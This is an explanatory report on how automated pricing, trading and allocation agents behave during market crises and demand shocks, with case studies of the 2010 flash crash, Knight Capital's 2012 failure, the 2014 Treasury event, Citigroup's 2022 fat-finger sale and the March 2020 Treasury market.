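# How autonomous pricing, trading and allocation agents behave in crises and sudden demand shocks

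## What changes for an automated market agent in a crisis?

Automated market agents are programs that set prices, trade securities or allocate scarce goods without a person approving each action. Online shops, ride-hailing companies, banks, investment funds and public bodies run them, mostly in conditions close to what their designers expected. In a crisis, conditions move away from those expectations, but the software keeps making decisions at its usual speed. For example, share prices may drop by several per cent in minutes, or a storm may double the number of people who want a taxi. A demand shock is a sudden, large change in how much people want to buy or sell at the usual price.

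Automated market agents handle pricing, trading or allocation. An online shop's pricing agent checks rivals' prices every few minutes and adjusts the shop's own. A pension fund may use a trading agent to sell a large holding in hundreds of small orders over the day, so that no single order moves the price much. An allocation agent decides who gets something, often at an unchanged price, as when a supermarket's website assigns delivery slots. Some systems combine these tasks. A ride-hailing app, for example, raises fares when riders outnumber drivers (surge pricing) and also assigns drivers to riders.

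### From fixed rules to language models

The simplest agents follow fixed rules written entirely by a person, such as "charge a penny less than the cheapest rival, but never less than cost". For agents that use a learned model, a person chooses the objective and the data, and a statistical procedure works out the rule. The agent might estimate from past sales how many units will sell at each price, then pick the price with the highest expected revenue. Language-model agents are the furthest from fixed rules. They make decisions using a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text and takes instructions in ordinary words. Such an agent can read a supplier's email about a late shipment, look up the stock and change the price, even though nobody wrote a rule about late shipments.

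Predictability tends to fall along this scale. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), observes that many rules-based systems and narrow learned models behaved predictably once deployed. General-purpose models may answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings vary. If such a model quotes prices, two customers in the same position may get different quotes, and past test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave later. However, a fixed rule cannot account for anything its author left out, such as a flood or a closed border.

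How much a person still decides is a separate matter. Mills sets out five human roles, in order of rising machine autonomy:

- **Operator:** the person uses AI as a tool for a defined task.
- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI plan and act together.
- **Consultant:** the AI takes the lead and the person gives guidance.
- **Approver:** the AI prepares or starts actions and the person authorises the key steps.
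- **Observer:** the AI acts continuously within limits that people set beforehand, and the person monitors the results.

A system fully matches the definition of an automated agent only when its human user is an observer. A crude fixed rule can have that much autonomy, sending thousands of orders a day that nobody looks at, while a sophisticated language model may only summarise documents for an operator. Mills also warns that people apply "agentic" loosely, sometimes to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy.

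### Order books, liquidity and market makers

Most stock exchanges match trades through an order book, a running list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell, with the quantity at each price. Suppose the highest bids for a share are 300 shares at £9.99, 500 at £9.98 and 1,000 at £9.95, and the lowest offer to sell is £10.01. Somebody who sells 1,000 shares at once uses up the first two bids and a fifth of the third. The seller gets an average price of just under £9.98, and the best bid falls by four pence to £9.95.

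Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and the book above has a fair amount of it. If most of the buyers leave, the remaining bids might be for 100 shares at £9.99, 100 at £9.90, 100 at £9.50 and 700 at £9.00. The same sale of 1,000 shares would then bring in about £9.24 a share on average. The last shares would sell for £9.00, a tenth below the starting price, even though nothing about the company has changed and the seller has done nothing unusual.

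Many of the bids and offers in a book come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices, called the bid-offer spread. In the first example, the spread is two pence a share. Market making is profitable while buyers and sellers arrive in roughly equal numbers. When nearly everyone sells, the market maker accumulates shares that are losing value, perhaps from people with better information, and two pence a share does not cover the risk. It then widens the spread, offers smaller quantities or stops quoting, which protects the market maker but thins the book for everyone else. On large exchanges, market makers are mostly programs, and they often pull back because of a risk limit that the firm set deliberately.

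The spread is therefore a measure of liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the minutes of the body that monitors threats to UK financial stability, used spreads this way when it reported that the UK government bond market was functioning well in November 2026, with spreads within their historical norms.

### Four changes in a crisis

**Inputs leave the familiar range.** Suppose a shop's model has learned, from prices between £8 and £12, that daily sales equal 200 minus ten times the price. Revenue is highest at £10, where the shop sells 100 units. Then an emergency raises the 200 to 600, and the shop has 150 units in stock. If the model keeps its old estimate, it still charges £10, so 500 people want the product and 350 leave with nothing. If it re-estimates quickly, the price that brings in the most revenue from 150 units is £45. A designer who tested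 the model only on ordinary weeks did not choose either outcome. Pandemic prices on Amazon raised this problem in practice. Mills describes a slower version, called model drift, in which performance worsens as products and customers change. A shock can worsen performance in an afternoon, before any scheduled review.

**The agent's actions change its later inputs.** This can happen even when the agent follows a fixed rule, as leveraged exchange-traded funds do. A fund that promises twice the daily return of a share index holds £200 of shares for every £100 of investors' money. If the index falls by 10 per cent, the shares are worth £180 and the investors' money has shrunk to £80. To restore the two-to-one ratio, the fund must hold £160 of shares, so it sells £20 of them into a falling market. A fund with leverage L and investors' money E before the fall must sell L(L − 1)E times the fractional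 fall. On a quiet day these trades are small and the market absorbs them. In a crisis the sales push the price down further, and the fund uses the lower price in its next calculation. The Bank of England record cites recent volatility in South Korean shares as evidence that such rebalancing can amplify falls.

**Many agents respond to one signal.** A market can function despite large individual errors if they cancel out. Suppose 100 agents each estimate the value of a share, with a typical error of 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the average estimate is off by about 1 per cent. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ], where σ is the typical error and N is the number of agents. At ρ = 0.5, the average is off by about 7 per cent, and adding another thousand agents barely improves it. Agents that share the same data,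 supplier's model or risk limit will have correlated errors. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this possibility in November 2026, with the example of traders who use a small group of AI models with overlapping training data.

The Committee's concern extends to agents that act as their owners intended. If many of them respond alike to information or incentives, they could speed up movements of deposits and investments and so add to volatility. For example, an agent that moves a customer's savings out of a weakening bank serves that customer well, but if a million agents do the same, the bank may fail.

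**People have less time to step in.** In the flash crash of 2010, prices moved very sharply and mostly reversed within minutes, leaving people little time to discuss a response. Barr warns that agents may also move deposits faster than banks can respond. A crisis weakens human oversight even where a firm has it. Mills notes that oversight deteriorates when reviewers have too much to review, lack the right information or rely too readily on what the model produces. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and refers the unusual 1 per cent to a reviewer, who can reasonably check those 100 cases in a day. If a shock makes 30 per cent of the actions unusual, the reviewer has 3,000 cases and will either approve them unread or cause long delays.

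These changes reinforce one another. A learned model makes larger errors outside the range of its training data, and agents that share a model make similar errors. Their trades move the price, and the agents take the new price as input before anyone has reviewed what happened. Trade size therefore matters in design, because an agent that trades in small amounts relative to the market can misjudge a crisis badly and still harm mainly its owner.

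### False shocks and real ones

A shock is false when an error or a rumour caused it, and real when something has become scarcer or less valuable. An extra zero in a sell order produces a false shock, and a faulty software update might too. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how a single supplier's update could lead trading systems at several firms to miscalculate their risk at the same time. The conflict in the Middle East has produced a real shock by disrupting energy markets and supply chains. The Committee's record calls the result a protracted negative supply shock, which correcting a data feed would not relieve.

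An agent should usually respond to a false shock by keeping the last reliable price, pausing and asking for confirmation. In a real shortage, pausing only postpones the decision. Somebody has to use less, pay more or go without, and if the price stays at its old level, the stock goes to whoever arrives first. That doesn't settle whether the price should rise, but the agent still has to decide.

An agent that mistakes a false shock for a real one sells near the bottom, and its sales deepen the fall. If it instead dismisses a real shock as false, it keeps trading at the old price, so a shop sells out in an hour and a market maker buys from better-informed sellers. A single emergency control has difficulty handling both mistakes. Some have proposed kill switches for AI trading that would stop an agent at once and cancel its open orders. These suit an agent that is acting on bad data, but during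 a real shock, stopping a market maker that is working properly takes away liquidity when other traders most need it.

In the first minutes, price data alone may not be enough to tell the two cases apart, since both can show falling prices and few buyers in the order book. A second data supplier, a stock count or a call to the firm that placed the order can provide useful evidence, but all of these take time.

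Some shocks also change from one kind to another. A rumour that a bank is short of cash may start out false, but if enough depositors withdraw their money in response, the bank does run short. Other shocks combine both kinds from the start. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, the shares of AI-related companies fell sharply. According to the Bank of England record, the fall happened because investors reassessed the scale, pace and cost of AI investment, and some hedge funds amplified it by selling to reduce their borrowing. Part of the fall therefore reflected news about the companies and part came from the market's own mechanics. A program that used only price data would have had trouble telling how much each contributed.

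### How much autonomy firms have granted

The best recent figures on the newer kinds of agent come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published jointly. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to do so within a year.

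| What the firm's AI agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, and the last row represents about two firms. Firms also give agents more freedom elsewhere than in markets. DIGIT reports that no more than 9 per cent of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

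The Financial Policy Committee reached a compatible view. In March 2026 it found little evidence that the financial system was using advanced AI in ways that would pose systemic risk. On 19 November it judged that adoption of agentic AI in systemically important functions "continued to appear limited", and that safeguards needed to keep pace as firms delegate more authority.

CIO Dive cites a much higher count from a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93 per cent of those gave the agents autonomy. Much of the gap may be due to different definitions of autonomy. An agent that executes actions within predefined rules has some autonomy, and nearly half of the British firms had such an agent. An earlier Bank of England study also put full autonomy at 2 per cent, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy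 fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported, but it counted uses of AI while the 2026 figure counts firms, so the two are not directly comparable.

The percentage of firms is a poor measure of what could happen to a market, because the firms reported on themselves and a large bank counts the same as a small insurer. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, notes that ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the AI systems in the survey. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems from outside suppliers, against 77 per cent for those they had built themselves. Shared suppliers make it harder for a firm to find out beforehand whether its agent would trade like other firms' agents,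 though they do not prove that it would.

The low figures for AI agents also exclude most existing automation. A firm can truthfully report that no AI agent executes its trades even if conventional algorithms send its orders all day. These older programs, most of which are much closer to fixed rules than to language models, have already operated through several market crises.

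## What did trading algorithms do in flash crashes?

The best-known flash crash hit the United States on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them over the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that no news about the economy or the companies could explain such a fall and recovery. Later failures had quite different causes, including forgotten code and a number typed into the wrong box.

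### A sale with no price limit

Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the afternoon's events in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, whose main findings came out that September. *The Flash Crash*, a separate study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the reconstruction at length.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that trade electronically in Chicago and track the S&P 500 share index. Each was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000. An investor who owns American shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis instead of the shares. If the market drops, the investor gains on the contracts about what the shares lose. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1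 billion, for this purpose. Bad news from Europe had already unsettled the market, and the number of outstanding orders to buy and sell E-minis was shrinking.

The company left the timing to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones. The algorithm's target was to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute. Its settings included no minimum price and no minimum time for the sale.

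High-frequency traders, whose programs trade thousands of times a day and hold each position only briefly, bought many of the contracts at first. Longer-term investors also bought some. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis and simultaneously sold the matching shares to profit from any gap between the two prices, which carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the share market. The high-frequency traders soon resold their contracts, often to one another, so contracts changed hands rapidly without reaching anyone who meant to keep them.

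By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers were leaving. At 2:45:28 the bids in the E-mini order book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. The price had fallen by nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes.

At that second an automatic safeguard at the exchange, called Stop Logic, paused trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When few buy orders are waiting, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic paused the E-mini if such a chain would have moved the price more than six index points, then about half a per cent. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

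When trading resumed, prices steadied and then climbed. By 2:55 the E-mini was back where it had been before the plunge. The fund company had sold less than half of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold about 40,000 after the pause. Prices recovered during those sales because buyers had come back.

But the pause covered only the futures, and some shares fell furthest after it ended. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Many of these trades were for small investors, some of whom had placed stop orders that turned into sales at whatever price was available.

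### Why the selling sped up

An algorithm that sells a fixed share of trading volume sells faster when the market is busy and slower when it is quiet. This works as long as volume and liquidity rise together. On 6 May 2010, liquidity collapsed as volume rose sharply, so the rule led to faster selling when the market was less able to absorb it.

In Kirilenko and colleagues' data, about 2.4 million E-minis changed hands on each of the three days before the crash, or 5,900 a minute over a 405-minute day. At nine per cent of that normal volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to complete the whole sale. On 6 May it sold 35,000 contracts in about thirteen minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, which was five times as fast.

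Other people's trading was heavy that afternoon and explains part of the difference. But the algorithm's own sales also entered the volume figure that set its pace. Suppose that others would trade B contracts a minute anyway, and that each contract the algorithm sells leads to k resales, as the first buyer passes it to a second, the second to a third and so on. The volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V(t − 1)

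and it settles at B / [1 − 0.09 × (1 + k)], provided that the bracket is above zero. With B at 10,000, the results are:

| Resales per contract sold (k) | Total volume per minute once it settles | Contracts the algorithm sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 3 | 15,600 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 27,000 | 2,400 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

These values of k are illustrative, but any rule of this kind produces the same pattern. The first few resales add little, and later ones add much more. Above about ten resales per contract, volume never settles, and the algorithm sells faster every minute until it finishes its order or the buyers run out.

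Volume from resales is also a poor guide to how much the market can absorb. A contract that changes hands ten times in a minute adds ten to the volume, although only one buyer has to keep it. On 6 May, about sixteen high-frequency accounts made nearly 29 per cent of the day's trades by volume, or well over a million contracts, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000.

If the algorithm had been set with a minimum price, it would have stopped selling when the price fell below it. That would have left the fund company's hedge unfinished, which might have led to large losses if the fall had lasted.

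### Competing explanations

To examine whether high-frequency traders caused the crash or made it worse, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts they picked out the intermediaries, which bought and sold all day while holding little. An intermediary's closing position had to average no more than 5 per cent of its daily trading volume, and its position during the day had to stay close to the closing one. They classified accounts using only the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect its label. They called the sixteen most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 on a typical day, market makers.

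Neither the market makers nor the high-frequency traders were big enough to absorb the sale. The market makers together never held more than about 1,500 contracts, and the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the excess, and some of them were probably selling shares to offset their purchases.

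The high-frequency traders therefore probably did not trigger the fall, but they did add to it. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, accepting existing bids instead of waiting for buyers, and the price dropped considerably further. That was a large sale for an order book whose bids had fallen to about 1,000 contracts by 2:45:28. The market makers kept what they had bought until after the pause.

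A 2011 draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had worsened it. The later version draws no causal conclusion from the link between traders' holdings and prices, since each affects the other. Its main finding is that this link was the same for high-frequency traders during the crash as on the days before. Their programs apparently traded as usual, but on 6 May, unlike on an ordinary day, hardly anybody else was there to buy when they sold. The records cover only completed trades, so they cannot show who cancelled their bids, and the disappearance of bids is a large part of what needs explaining.

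Waddell & Reed denied causing any disruption. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company argued that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the E-mini had rallied during its sale. Both statements can be true even if the algorithm contributed to the crash, because the rally came in the second part of the sale and 6 May was not a normal day. The regulators found that the sale produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position since the start of that year. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that the sale was a genuine hedge and that the exchange's safeguards had worked as designed. A genuine hedge can still move a market, so the seller's motive has little bearing on whether the sale caused the crash.

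Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, give arbitrageurs a larger role than the regulators do. As long as arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell shares, a seller in Chicago can in effect reach buyers in New York. If they stop, the seller has only the bidders in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen find evidence, which they call suggestive, that this link broke during the crash. Their account adds to the regulators' account more than it contradicts it, because it helps explain why a sale of that size suddenly found so few buyers.

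US prosecutors later named a different culprit, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home near London's Heathrow airport. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted using an automated program, among other methods, for spoofing from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, and Sarao's large offers to sell made supply look greater than it was. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in November 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that authorities believed his bogus trades helped to start the crash. He had already spent four months in jail, and BNN Bloomberg's *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020) gives the sentence as a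 year of home detention.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim by rebuilding the E-mini order book to the millisecond, ten price levels deep on each side. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell came to heavily outweigh bids, as spoofing would produce, but only at prices well away from the best ones. Imbalances that deep in the book had almost no effect on later prices, although experts for the government had found large effects. Aldrich and colleagues therefore think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. But they say the available data could not rule out the possibility that other firms' algorithms used the deep price levels as a signal and withdrew because of it.

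Sarao's guilty plea does not settle whether his spoofing caused the crash, because it meant the claim was never tested at trial. He also ran his program for more than five years, and American shares had only one crash like this in that time. This suggests that spoofing alone was not enough to cause the crash, though it could have contributed. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been so close to a tipping point that any of millions of orders could have set it off. If so, it is more useful to explain why there were so few orders in the book than to identify the one that triggered the crash.

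The reason for the recovery is also uncertain. The regulators and Kirilenko and colleagues credit the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reported prices for SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, became steadily more out of date from about the moment the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label late prices as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust their data, and returned once they could see which prices to disregard. But the delays may equally have been a by-product of frantic trading, and the researchers call this part of their work preliminary. Heavy message traffic cannot explain the crash by itself, because the exchange handled a record number of messages one day in August 2011, under similar stress, without such a plunge.

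The best-supported of these accounts is that a very large sale hit a thin market. Aldrich and colleagues simulated a market with such a sale and few longer-term traders, and it produced a flash crash without spoofing or news. But nobody can test whether the real crash would have happened without the sale, and outside researchers have never seen the code of the algorithms that were trading that afternoon.

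### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

As far as anyone knows, the programs that traded in the 2010 crash worked as designed. By contrast, a program at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, did not work as designed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces that failure back nine years.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it.

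In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

After the market opened, flagged orders that reached the eighth server triggered the old code. Without its counter, the code kept trading after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Other firms' programs could not easily tell that the orders did not reflect real demand, because the trades were binding on Knight.

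Knight's attempted fix made things worse. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted stocks and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million and paid a further $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. Within a year, its parent company had merged with another trading firm.

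Between 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it, so anyone watching had to know the limit already.

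Knight lacked an automatic stop at the last point before orders left the firm. A check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have caught the fault almost at once, as would a firm-wide position limit that blocked new orders. Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk mistakenly quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send wrong orders for other reasons.

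### The Treasury market, 15 October 2014

US government bonds (Treasuries) trade in one of the largest and most liquid markets in the world, and by 2014 much of that trading was automated. At 8:30 a.m. on 15 October that year, retail sales figures came out slightly worse than expected. Investors bought Treasuries, which pushed prices up and yields down. (A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys at the current price, so it falls when the price rises.) This first fall in yields was significant, but it followed economic news.

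An hour later, at 9:33, Treasury prices began to move sharply and then reversed, all within twelve minutes and with no apparent news, according to *Joint Staff Report*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues, who worked on the official investigation. The yield on ten-year Treasuries moved within a range of 37 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that day but closed only 6 below its opening level, according to the law firm Proskauer. For a ten-year bond, 37 basis points is a price move of roughly 3 per cent. A share can move that much on an ordinary day, but for a Treasury it is extreme.

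Five public bodies examined the day using trading data unavailable to outsiders and published their findings nine months later in the *Joint Staff Report* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015). They found no clear, single cause comparable to Waddell & Reed's order or Knight's eighth server.

It is easier to identify what amplified the move than what triggered it. In announcing the findings, the U.S. Department of the Treasury mentioned that trading volumes reached a record for the day and that liquidity deteriorated during the narrow window. Heavy trading and a shortage of liquidity occurred together, as in 2010, so a rule that treated volume as a sign of a healthy market would have failed here too.

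The move reversed without any known intervention. There is no single loss to compare with Knight's, because each trader who bought at the top bought from someone who sold there. No one can confidently name a control that would have prevented the move. There was no obvious coding fault or outsized order for a check to catch. Controls that respond to market conditions, such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, can act whatever the cause. But it is far from clear that a pause would have helped, since the disorder ended without one after twelve minutes.

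### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had many more safeguards than Knight, and several of them worked. On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order-entry screen had separate fields for a basket's value and its number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At nearly $7,700 a unit, the basket came to $444 billion.

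The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates UK financial markets, describes a coincidence that hid the error. The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the units by the previous day's price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field read −58,000,000, as the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

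A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which cancel an order whatever the trader does, but most came from soft blocks, which the trader can override. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, including the warning about the basket's total value, which showed no figure because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion.

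| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refuses orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The controls removed about 94 per cent of the basket by value, but the remainder was still more than 400 times the intended sale. The checks at entry mostly covered one stock at a time. The limit on a single order was $2 billion, high enough to let through dozens of orders that were each larger than the entire intended basket.

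An algorithm then began to sell in 13 countries. It aimed for the volume-weighted average price, so it spread each sale over the day and sold more when it expected more trading. This slow schedule probably saved Citigroup from a far larger loss, because less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm had gone out when the trader cancelled the order. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the selling, but it offers no other explanation.

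The sale ran for just under fourteen minutes, and none of the people assigned to monitor trading stopped it. The desk that normally watched internal orders had handed over to another team at 8:48 because of staff leave. That team did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It saw the market falling, and called other desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's bank supervisor. That risk team sent an email at 9:31, after the sale had ended. The trader had noticed at 9:07 that the firm's risk system showed a large and growing bet against European shares, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts.

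By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

The most important control missing in London was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Its limit was $4 billion by the time of the error, and it would have cancelled the entire basket before any shares were sold. London got the same block eleven days after the error. The PRA adds that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but never followed an order through all of them, and that supervisors and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly criticised its trading controls.

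Citigroup had also weakened another safeguard, which suspended an order if the stock's price moved more than a set percentage after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices much more volatile than usual, staff raised that limit from 5 per cent to 15 per cent, presumably so that ordinary orders would not keep being suspended. Nobody reviewed the setting after markets calmed down. In May 2022 the control suspended only 8 of the 284 orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5 per cent. Citigroup restored the 5 per cent limit four days after the error.

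## What did automated traders and liquidation systems do in longer panics?

The 2010 flash crash lasted about twenty minutes, and buyers came back without a rescue. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, investors sold for weeks. A trading firm can stop trading for a few bad minutes and lose little, but in a panic that lasts weeks it has to decide how much to trade while conditions stay bad. Borrowers may not have that choice, because lenders' software sells their collateral once it loses too much value. Two crypto crashes, in 2020 and 2025, show what such software does when buyers are scarce.

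### US Treasuries in March 2020

Frightened investors usually buy Treasuries. In March 2020, however, many sold them because they needed cash to repay their own investors or meet demands for collateral, according to the Financial Stability Board's international review, *Liquidity in Core Government Bond Markets* (2022).

Michael Fleming and Francisco Ruela measured the loss of liquidity for Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the New York Fed. They rebuilt the order book of BrokerTec, the main electronic platform where dealers and trading firms trade Treasuries with one another. For five- and ten-year notes, depth, the quantity on offer at the best prices, fell to as little as 10 per cent of its average since the 2007–09 financial crisis. The spread on the ten-year note only doubled, so anyone who watched spreads alone would have missed most of the deterioration. The spread on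 the thirty-year bond rose to more than six times its average, while its depth fell less, to 38 per cent of average. At the worst point, a given amount of net buying or selling moved prices five to six times as far as usual. Trading was still heavy, as in 2010, and daily volume had just reached a record of over $1 trillion.

*What Do Quoted Spreads Tell Us About Machine Trading* (Dobrev and Meldrum, 2020) examined the same platform millisecond by millisecond. On an ordinary day in February, the spread on ten-year notes moved between two values one tick apart (a tick is the smallest price step, about 1.6 cents per $100 of bonds). On 13 March it swung between one tick and more than ten. Someone who bought $1 million of notes and immediately sold them would have lost about $160 at the narrowest spread and $1,600 or more at the widest. Large orders were using up the waiting quotes faster than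 new ones arrived. During the Treasury market's flash event of October 2014, fast traders also offered smaller quantities, but they replaced their quotes quickly enough to keep spreads narrow.

These swings favored execution algorithms that waited for the order book to refill. The average spread was much lower when Dobrev and Meldrum weighted each spread by the amount traded at it, so some algorithms must have waited. An algorithm that traded at fixed intervals would have paid roughly the unweighted average.

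Spreads on currency futures widened more than those on most Treasury futures, while spreads on oil futures hardly changed. Spreads on S&P 500 futures widened less than those on currency futures, which is mildly reassuring about automated market making in equities. But spreads can stay narrow while depth disappears, as they nearly did in the ten-year note.

### Malfunction or risk control?

Much of the automated quoting in Treasuries comes from principal trading firms, which trade at high speed with their own money and usually end the day holding little. They accounted for 21 per cent of all Treasury trading in the last nine months of 2019, against 54 per cent for dealers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Principal Trading Firm Activity in Treasury Cash Markets, Accessible Data* (2020). But they did most of the trading on electronic interdealer platforms.

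Staff of five US agencies reviewed what happened there in a report the U.S. Treasury announced in November 2021. *US Dealing with Market Functioning Issues in US Treasuries* (Lambert, 2021) reports that trading firms' share of activity on these platforms fell from just over 60 per cent on 9 March, a normal level, to 45 per cent a week later. Dealers' volumes also fell, but less sharply.

The Treasury futures market held up better. *Market Liquidity in Treasury Futures Market During March 2020* (Gousgounis, Mixon and colleagues, 2025) uses confidential records that identify both traders in each ten-year futures trade. Trading firms usually supply about 70 per cent of the standing orders that others trade against, and bank dealers about 15 per cent. In March 2020 the trading firms supplied less relative to total volume and the dealers supplied more, but the trading firms still provided most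 of the liquidity. The trading firms' quotes narrowed spreads on average, while the dealers' extra quotes had no clear effect.

That last result is less certain than the others. The statistical model assumes that traders see the spread first and then decide whether to quote. If that order is reversed, the trading firms' quotes appear to widen spreads at first and narrow them only afterwards. The spread was also at its minimum of one tick in 94 per cent of observations, which left little variation to explain.

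The retreat looks much more like risk control than malfunction, and none of this research traces it to broken code or bad data. For example, a firm willing to lose $1 million in a bad minute can hold up to $1 billion of bonds if such a minute moves prices by 0.1 per cent, but only $200 million if it moves them by 0.5 per cent. Principal trading firms often have less capital to absorb losses than dealers do, so they have good reason to follow such a rule strictly. Dobrev and Meldrum write that the pullback by fast traders "may have been a rational response" to volatility and uncertainty.

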